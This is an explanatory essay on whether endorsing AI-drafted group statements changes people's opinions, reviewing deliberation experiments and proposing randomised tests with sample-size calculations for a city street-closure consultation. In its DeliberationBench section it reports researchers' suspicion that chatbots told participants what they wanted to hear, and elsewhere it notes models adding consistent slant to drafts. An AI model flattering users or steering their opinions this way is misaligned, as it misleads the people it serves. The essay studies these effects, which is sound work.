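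People noticed some of the movement. In 30 per cent of the surveys taken after each question, they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 per cent they said it hadn't changed. Yet in 67 per cent they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, people said both that their view was unchanged and that the group's text expressed it best. The text may have put their existing opinion better than they had, as many of Röttger's participants said of the model's paragraphs. Or they may have changed their minds without noticing, as Bem and McConnell's essay writers did.

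The article reports no measurement after the session ended. The researchers could have repeated the earlier questions when members of the citizens' assembly came back a week later, but each session covered new ones. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports a longer follow-up. In its experiment with 811 people, a chatbot argued for more moderate views on American support for Ukraine, and the effect was still there a month later. However, the chatbot used arguments, so the result doesn't show how long an effect of endorsement would last.

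### What the comparison groups separate

At least four things could have changed people's attitudes in the main experiments: new information, learning what the others thought, the wording of the statement, and the act of endorsing it. Two other experiments left out parts of the procedure. The table shows what people did in each experiment.

| | Main experiments | Opinions only | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
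| Wrote their own opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the other members' opinions in full | No | Yes | No |
| Read a drafted group statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rated their agreement with a group statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrote a critique | Yes | No | No |
| Change in the agreement score | Up 6 to 9 points | Down 0.5 points | Similar convergence when the human's statement won |

In the opinions-only experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's paragraphs. They had access to all the facts and arguments the machine could have drawn on and learned what the others thought, but their groups didn't converge. Information or knowledge of other people's views therefore probably wasn't enough to produce the change in the main experiments.

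There are two reasons for caution. The agreement score measures only whether groups converged, so people in the opinions-only groups may have changed their minds in opposite directions. The article also describes these people as an additional cohort rather than a randomly assigned part of the main experiments, so they may have differed from the other participants in ways that affected the result.

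A drafted statement can also influence a reader by presenting the group as agreed. Disagreement that she could see in five separate paragraphs is hidden in a text beginning "We believe". She may move towards the stated view because the group seems to share it, even if the draft contains no argument that is new to her.

The human-mediator experiment suggests that the machine wasn't essential for opinions to converge. One member of each group wrote a statement, which competed with one from the machine. The machine's statement won 56 per cent of the time, but an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human's won. Nobody wrote critiques in this experiment, so writing one probably isn't necessary either.

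The last two possible causes can't be separated, because everyone who read a group statement also rated it, ranked it and, in the main experiments, chose a final version.

Tessler and colleagues found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly ended up closer to where the rest of their group had started. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But the same pattern would appear if endorsing the statement had caused the shift, or if people endorsed it because its arguments had already persuaded them. It could appear even if nobody's opinion had changed, because an endorsement, like a choice between holiday destinations, can reveal a preference that the first rating missed.

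### Experiments since 2024

Later studies have varied who does the talking and when the AI steps in. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares groups facilitated by a language model with unassisted groups. Members of the facilitated groups sent nearly 60 per cent more messages aimed at consensus, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. If a quarter of unassisted groups voted unanimously, that would mean about 60 per cent of facilitated groups did. But people can vote for an option just to settle the matter, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that they all came to favour it.

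Opinions can also change before a group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. Their opinions changed after this reflection, while other participants' changed after the group discussion. No one had a drafted statement to endorse. If the city compares opinions only at the start and end of its consultation, it could credit the statement with changes that happened when residents first thought about the question.

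*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because most people don't have time to read drafts and return to a discussion. Someone who approves a text after this process will have spent less time thinking about it than a participant in the 2024 experiments. She would have fewer arguments of her own that could persuade her, but she would also have less of her own thinking to check the text against.

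In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants wrote down a view, read an AI model's summary of it and said whether it captured what they meant. Anyone who said no could rewrite the summary. Participants then rated their agreement with the issue from 0 to 100. Because this first rating came after the approval, it can't show whether approving the summary had already changed their opinion.

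A limited search, mainly of preprints, found no experiment that randomly assigned people either to endorse an AI-drafted group statement or only to read it, though one may exist.

In the closest precedent, people wrote the statements themselves. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) describes a 2006 experiment in which 135 Finns considered whether their country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They read briefing material, heard a panel of experts and talked in small groups. Some groups, chosen at random, then decided by secret ballot, while the others had to write a common statement. Opinion changes and signs of social pressure were much the same under both procedures.

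People in the statement groups did learn more about energy. *Deliberation and civic virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2010) reports a similar pattern for political trust and willingness to act together. So agreeing on a text may have made people think harder without changing their opinions further. But with about 67 people in each condition, the experiment was likely to detect an effect on opinions only if it was about d = 0.5 or larger. A secret ballot is also an endorsement, so the experiment compared two ways of endorsing something and had no condition in which people endorsed nothing.

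### How this differs from the earlier experiments

People know that a model wrote the statement, so altered memory should contribute much less to attitude change than it may have in the Swedish survey. But knowing this probably won't make the statement's arguments less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) supports this, and the warnings about biased writing assistants didn't clearly reduce the assistants' influence either.

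People who record their own view first should also be harder to move, since they can compare the draft with what they recorded. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had given a rating and written a paragraph within the past hour, so anyone who wanted to look consistent had a reason to stay near that rating. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, but that prediction matters less when people like the draft enough to feel little conflict.

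Criticising the draft may weaken people's attachment to it but strengthen their attachment to the revised version. A resident who writes that the draft leaves out deliveries has made an argument against it, and people tend to be persuaded by their own arguments. If the revision then includes delivery hours, part of the text is hers, and she may defend the rest more readily. The preference for revised statements is consistent with this, although people may have preferred them simply because they were better.

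Most people will also see a position they can accept, since the software selects statements it predicts the members will like. Self-perception is therefore a more likely cause of change than dissonance, but there is also less room for attitudes to change. The extra effect of endorsing a draft should be smaller than the shift after an altered answer in the Swedish survey. This is an inference from the differences between the settings, and if it is wrong, the critique stage is the most likely reason.

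### The case for changing minds

If a resident moves from 4 to 6 because she learns that shops on a similar street kept their customers, the consultation has worked as intended. People deliberate partly to find out whether their first opinion was good.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) develops this argument into a way of judging the influence of AI. Its standard is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the resulting changes of opinion are legitimate because people change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they accept. Under this standard, people can agree that a process was fair even if they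 disagree about which way opinion should have moved.

Then 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models. About three-quarters discussed policies from four earlier Deliberative Polls, including tax reform and fossil-fuel emissions, and the rest talked about travel. Across the 65 proposals, the opinions of people who discussed policy tended to move in the same direction as opinions had in the polls. There was no sign of this among people who talked about travel.

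Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on political questions after the chats, and by 1.30 on questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include the ordinary variation also seen in unaltered answers in the Swedish survey. The chats did shift opinions compared with the travel group, but by less than these averages.

The chats also barely changed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models gave people the answers they wanted to hear. The Habermas Machine did make groups less divided, which looks more like the result of a successful poll. But its designers trained it to win agreement, so convergence alone isn't a sign that people reasoned well.

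Hewitt and colleagues accept that opinions can move in the same direction for different reasons. If signing a statement made people favour it a little more, and a Deliberative Poll would have moved them the same way, the benchmark would count the change in the procedure's favour even if nobody had considered any reasons. Deliberative Polls also end with a survey rather than a text to approve, so they don't show what a legitimate effect of approval would look like.

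### Influence without reasons

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), deliberative democracy gets its legitimacy from the quality of people's reasoning rather than from adding up their preferences. That idea supports welcoming changes of mind that come from reasons, but it counts against changes that come from the act of signing, because a person learns nothing new about traffic by signing a statement about it.

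*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection by Volpe, who argues that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

The system's designers also influence which statement people see. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg made this point in a letter to *Science*, which Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued at the same time?* Different rules for combining the same rankings can produce different winners. Suppose three of five residents rank closing the street all weekend first, Sundays only second and no closure third. The other two rank Sundays only first, no closure second and the whole weekend third. The Habermas Machine's counting rule picks any statement that beats each of the others head to head, so the whole weekend wins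 by three to two. If the designers instead gave two points for each first place and one for each second, Sundays only would win by seven points to six.

Suppose the resident could accept either statement, and signing one makes her favour it by half a point more. The counting rule would then have influenced her opinion of the street without giving her a reason to prefer one plan. Evidence about deliveries or lost trade would give her a reason, because it supports one plan better than the other. So one way to recognise influence without reasons is to ask whether the same procedure would have moved her just as far towards a rival draft.

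The language model can add a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several families introduce consistent biases when they draft or improve texts on disputed subjects. Its simulations suggest that these biases can grow as people influence one another. In their citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which groups moved (p = 0.15). But the estimate was in the direction of an influence, so the test doesn't rule out a modest one.

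Defenders of these systems can reply that somebody has to write the draft, and that a human chair also has preferences and favourite phrases. That is a fair answer to complaints about machines in particular, especially since human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence. Tessler and colleagues also report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, and say that an AI mediator should not manipulate people into agreement. But the absence of felt pressure is weak evidence that participants weren't influenced. People who infer an attitude from having signed a statement wouldn't feel pushed, just as most people who wrote with an opinionated assistant denied that it had influenced them.

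The critique stage is a better safeguard because it lets people change the text before they endorse it. But it mainly protects them from drafts they object to. A resident who would be content with either Sundays or the whole weekend has little reason to criticize whichever one the draft proposes.

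## How to test whether signing persuaded people

The resident's signature on the weekend-closure statement shows what she was willing to endorse when she signed, even if signing then makes her keener on the closure. That change becomes a problem when organisers rely on her later agreement, in a second round of voting, a revised draft or a follow-up survey that they cite as proof of support, because signing may have caused some of that agreement.

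### A majority that survives the summer

Suppose 100 residents consider the statement in March and 60 sign it. Over the summer the city tries out the closure, and the buses run late. In September it asks the same residents to vote on the plan again. If the city had never asked for signatures, 14 of the 60 supporters would have turned against the closure because of the buses, and 3 of the 40 opponents would have come round. That would leave

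60 − 14 + 3 = 49 in favour.

But suppose signing made supporters a little more attached to the plan, so that only 5 of them turn against it. The September result is then

60 − 5 + 3 = 58 in favour.

The council announces that most residents still want the closure despite the buses. Nine of the 58 votes for closure were cast only because of the signatures in March, and without those nine there would be no majority. The council wrongly treats the September vote as independent of the March one, although the March count was accurate and everyone voted honestly both times.

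A follow-up survey would have the same problem. It would find 55 of the 60 signers (92 per cent) still in favour, whereas 46 (77 per cent) would have been in favour if they had not signed. If a model then revised its draft using residents' September opinions, it would be relying partly on opinions that its first draft had helped to create.

The city can't detect any of this in its own records, because it has no comparable residents who weren't asked to sign in March.

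### Four groups

An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could measure the effect of signing. Everyone first rates the closure from 0 to 10. Three groups then read the same AI-drafted statement, while the fourth reads an equally long text about library opening hours. The first group only reads the statement, the researchers ask the second to sign it, and they ask the third to sign it and give reasons. People can refuse to sign, and anyone in the third group who refuses gives reasons for refusing instead. Everyone rates the closure again immediately afterwards and at least four weeks later.

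After people finish reading, the software should pick which of them to ask to sign. If it picked earlier, people who knew they would have to decide whether to sign might read more carefully, and the researchers could mistake the effect of careful reading for an effect of signing.

The library text matters because opinions can shift in any study. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions on political questions became more spread out after people discussed those questions with a chatbot. The increase was statistically significant, but it was not significantly different from the change among people who had chatted about travel (p = 0.07). Without the travel group, the evidence that the policy chats caused the increase would have looked stronger.

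Here are some invented results, with every group starting at an average of 5.0.

| Group | Straight afterwards | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Read it | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Read it, asked to sign | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Read it, asked to sign and give reasons | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Four weeks later, people who only read the statement score 0.3 points higher than those who never saw it. This difference is the effect of the text, including its arguments and whatever it reveals about the neighbours' views. Asking people to sign adds 0.2 points, and asking them for reasons adds another 0.2. The signing group rises from 5.0 to 5.6, so anyone who looked only at that group might credit the signature with the full 0.6 points, three times its real effect.

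The two later surveys also show that after four weeks, half of the effect of reading remains (0.3 of 0.6 points), as does two-thirds of the effect of being asked to sign (0.2 of 0.3 points).

These averages include everyone assigned to each group, so 0.2 is the effect of asking for a signature, whether or not people signed. If 70 per cent signed and the request had no effect on the rest, the effect on signers would be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29 points. But refusing might move people's attitudes in the opposite direction, as the Connecticut letter may have done to committed independents. The researchers can check for this by estimating the request's effect separately for people who began above 5 and people who began below.

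Asking for reasons could also have two opposing effects, as it seemed to in the Swedish survey, because some residents may decide not to sign once they have to give them. The researchers should therefore report how many people signed in each group as well as how their ratings changed.

One weakness is that people rate their opinion right after reading. That rating is itself a statement of opinion, and people may stick to it a month later. Researchers could check whether it makes opinions last longer by having a random half of each group skip it, though they would then measure the immediate effect less precisely.

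### How many people it would take

Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, derive the number of people needed to compare two groups when everyone has given a first rating:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, d is the effect size, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between first and later ratings. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80 per cent chance of reaching it if the effect is real.

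Adjusting for first ratings reduces the number of people needed, because much of the spread in later ratings was there from the start. If one resident began at 2 and another at 8, they will probably still differ a month later. The adjustment shrinks the variance (the square of the standard deviation) to 1 − ρ² of its original size, where ρ is the correlation between first and later ratings, and the number of people needed shrinks in proportion. If ρ is 0.7, then 1 − ρ² is 0.51, so the researchers need about half as many people.

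| Effect size | No first rating | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 392 per group | 294 per group | 200 per group |
| d = 0.1 | 1,568 per group | 1,176 per group | 800 per group |

In the invented results, signing had an effect of 0.2 points after four weeks. If the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.1, so the bottom row applies. The counts include only people who answer the last survey. If a fifth of participants drop out, each group must start with 1,000 people to end with 800, and the whole experiment needs 4,000. A researcher with less money could run only two groups, people who read the statement and people asked to sign it, since the effect of signing is the difference between them.

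These groups are far larger than is usual in this field. Sleegers and colleagues calculate that detecting even an effect of 0.43 requires 86 people per group, and none of the hundred or so earlier essay experiments they list had that many.

Subtracting each person's first rating from the later one and comparing the changes requires more people, because it brings in the random variation in the first rating. Borm and colleagues show that the original sample size is then multiplied by 2 − 2ρ instead of 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, researchers would need 60 per cent of the original sample instead of 51 per cent, and at 0.5 they would need all of it. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, add that changes are usually negatively correlated with first scores, so high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise even if nothing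 has happened to the people being rated.

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. They averaged 0.50 and were weaker over longer gaps. This is only a rough guide, because patients' ratings of their health may be less stable than residents' opinions of a street. But if researchers planned for 0.7 and got 0.5, their chance of detecting the effect would fall from 80 per cent to about 64 per cent. They could check the correlation partway through the study and update the sample size. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) describes a way to do this without revealing how the groups compare.

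### The first rating may hold people back

Recording people's opinions beforehand could also make them harder to persuade, because they may want their later answers to match. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no significant distortion of this kind in six experiments and recommended first ratings whenever possible. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported a much larger test, in which 13,163 Americans from three survey panels took part in six short political experiments and were randomly assigned to answer the question once or twice. Effects were smaller among people who answered twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

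Three of the six experiments had separate treatment and control groups, as the signing experiment would. Across the nine comparisons from those three, the typical effect was about a quarter smaller when people had given a first rating. If an effect of 0.1 shrank that much, to 0.075, the researchers would need about 1,420 people per group even with a correlation of 0.7, not many fewer than the 1,568 they would need without a first rating.

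Jordan and colleagues still recommend first ratings for most research, since the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. A stronger reason to use them here is that a model can't draft a group statement until people have given their opinions, so organisers need to know how signing affects people who have already stated a view.

Most of the pull towards the first answer might disappear if people gave it two weeks earlier instead of in the same session, although this is a guess. Some of them won't come back, however. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes that the expected gain in precision from an extra measurement assumes that adding it doesn't cause participants to drop out.

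### Two drafts, each with a fair claim

The four-group experiment can show that signing made people keener on a statement, but not whether signing a rival statement would have made them just as keen on that one. To test this, the city could randomly give each group of residents one of two defensible drafts, such as the winners under two different rules for counting votes. One draft proposes closing the street all weekend and the other only on Sundays. Half the groups with each draft would only read it, and the other half would also be asked to sign it.

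Suppose 72 per cent sign the weekend draft and 70 per cent sign the Sundays draft. The signatures alone can't show which plan has more support, because most residents would have approved either. The obvious way to find out is to ask everyone a month later which plan they prefer, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer Sundays only) to 10 (strongly prefer the whole weekend).

| | Weekend draft | Sundays draft | Gap |
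|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to sign | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Only read it | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

If the city had used only the weekend draft, it would have collected plenty of signatures, found an average of 6.0 in the later survey and concluded that residents preferred the whole weekend. With only the Sundays draft, it would have collected almost as many signatures, found an average of 4.8 and concluded the opposite. Neither the signatures nor the survey is good evidence of which draft was right.

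The signatures didn't cause all of this. Reading alone produced a gap of 0.8 points, so asking for signatures added

1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 points,

or a third of the total. The part that comes from reading may be harmless if each draft made good points that the other left out. The city could check by having some further groups read both drafts before stating a preference. The 0.4 points are harder to defend, because they come from the request to sign and not from anything in the drafts.

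Other results would give more reason to trust the signatures. If 75 per cent signed one draft and 40 per cent the other, the signatures would distinguish between the plans, even if signing also made people keener. If the gap were no larger among people asked to sign than among those who only read, there would be no evidence that the request itself had swayed anyone.

The test needs more people than a simple comparison because 0.4 is a difference between two differences, each with its own random error. With a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.7, each of the four cells in the table needs about 400 people instead of 200. Randomising whole groups raises the number further if members influence one another. The usual correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is how strongly members' answers resemble each other. For groups of five with r at 0.05,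 each cell needs about 480 people. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (2012) covers trials that randomise whole groups and record first ratings.

Showing every group both drafts would cost less, but the first draft could influence how people respond to the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging the two rounds estimates the effect correctly only if this carryover is equal on average in both orders. Otherwise, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers. If signing the weekend draft first shifted the next answer by 0.5 points and signing the Sundays draft first shifted it by 0.1, the estimate would be off by 0.2.

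Researchers can test for unequal carryover, but Liu and Zhang find that this test is generally less powerful than the test of the main effect, so failing to detect unequal carryover is only weak evidence that there is none. Researchers also can't assume that carryover is absent, because this experiment is meant to measure how one signature influences later opinions.

### A new opinion or a consistent answer

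Someone who remembers signing might rate the closure a 6 rather than a 4 to appear consistent to the people who collected her signature. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews the related problem of participants giving the answers they think researchers want. The World Bank's Development Impact blog lists several remedies for that problem, most of which should also help when people answer to appear consistent.

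One test is to have a different organisation run the follow-up survey for an apparently unrelated reason. The researchers could randomly assign half of each group to this survey and half to one from the city. If signing appears to add 0.4 points in the city's survey but only 0.1 in the other, about 0.3 points depend on who is asking. Detecting this difference takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The researchers would also have to link the two surveys, so they should get permission at the start to contact people about other studies.

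Changing the question makes it harder to repeat an old answer. Instead of asking about the closure again, the survey could ask whether delivery vans should be able to use the high street on Saturdays. A signer who was only keeping her answers consistent might not notice the connection. But if her answer doesn't change, her new opinion could also just be narrow, as may have happened in the experiments on Clinton and Trump, so it would be best to include the original question too.

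A choice that costs money gives people a reason to act on what they think. The researchers could give everyone £10 to divide between a group campaigning for car-free streets and one supporting local traders, as the debaters divided money between charities. Asking people only to donate to the campaign would be a poor test, because people who have agreed to one request are more likely to agree to another (the foot-in-the-door effect). Dividing money between two causes avoids the pressure to say yes, and people should do it in private. The amounts would still be only a rough measure of attitude, because someone might value local shops for reasons unrelated to traffic.

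Researchers can also hide individual answers completely by using list randomisation. They show half the people four statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus one in favour of the closure. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half of the people agree with the extra statement. With 200 people per list and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so this method could miss almost any realistic effect of signing.

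Asking people whether they have changed their minds is a poor substitute for these tests. Jordan and colleagues report that in one of Clifford's experiments, with 965 students, many people whose answers had changed said their opinions had not.

### What organisers can do without an experiment

Most cities won't recruit 4,000 people to study the effect of signing, but they can still take some inexpensive precautions. The case for these precautions is inferred from experiments on other kinds of endorsement.

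The easiest test is to record each person's first opinion, with the date and a sentence of reasons, before showing anyone a draft. The city can then report that 60 people signed and that 45 of them already favoured the closure, which is more informative than the number of signatures. It still wouldn't know whether the other 15 changed their minds because of the text or had been unsure how to use the scale. Recording opinions also takes residents' time, and the city has to protect a file of named people's political views. If the smaller effects that Jordan and colleagues found carry over to consultations, recording opinions may also make people slower to change their minds when they have good reason to.

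Organisers can also hold another vote after a delay and base the decision on that one. Some of the enthusiasm from the day will have faded by then, and people will have had time to hear objections. Besides the delay, the main drawback is that not everyone returns. Suppose 60 of 100 residents vote in favour, and a month later 50 of those supporters come back but only 20 of the 40 opponents. Support appears to rise from 60 to 71 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The city could detect this by comparing the stored first opinions of the people who returned with those of the people who didn't.

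A second vote also can't remove any lasting effect of the first signature, so it may be better to hold a single vote after a delay. Residents would receive the draft, wait two weeks and then decide whether to sign, with no earlier signature to live up to. They would probably have to reread the draft, and some never would.

Finally, organisers can avoid asking signers to defend the text in public, at least until the last vote is over. Someone who speaks for the closure at a meeting has to think of arguments for it, and her neighbours will remember which side she took. Both could make it harder for her to change her mind when the buses run late. This precaution has the biggest drawback, because a consultation is much less useful to people who are still deciding if nobody explains their position. Organisers could keep most of that usefulness by collecting reasons for and against the closure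 before the draft is written and publishing them without names.
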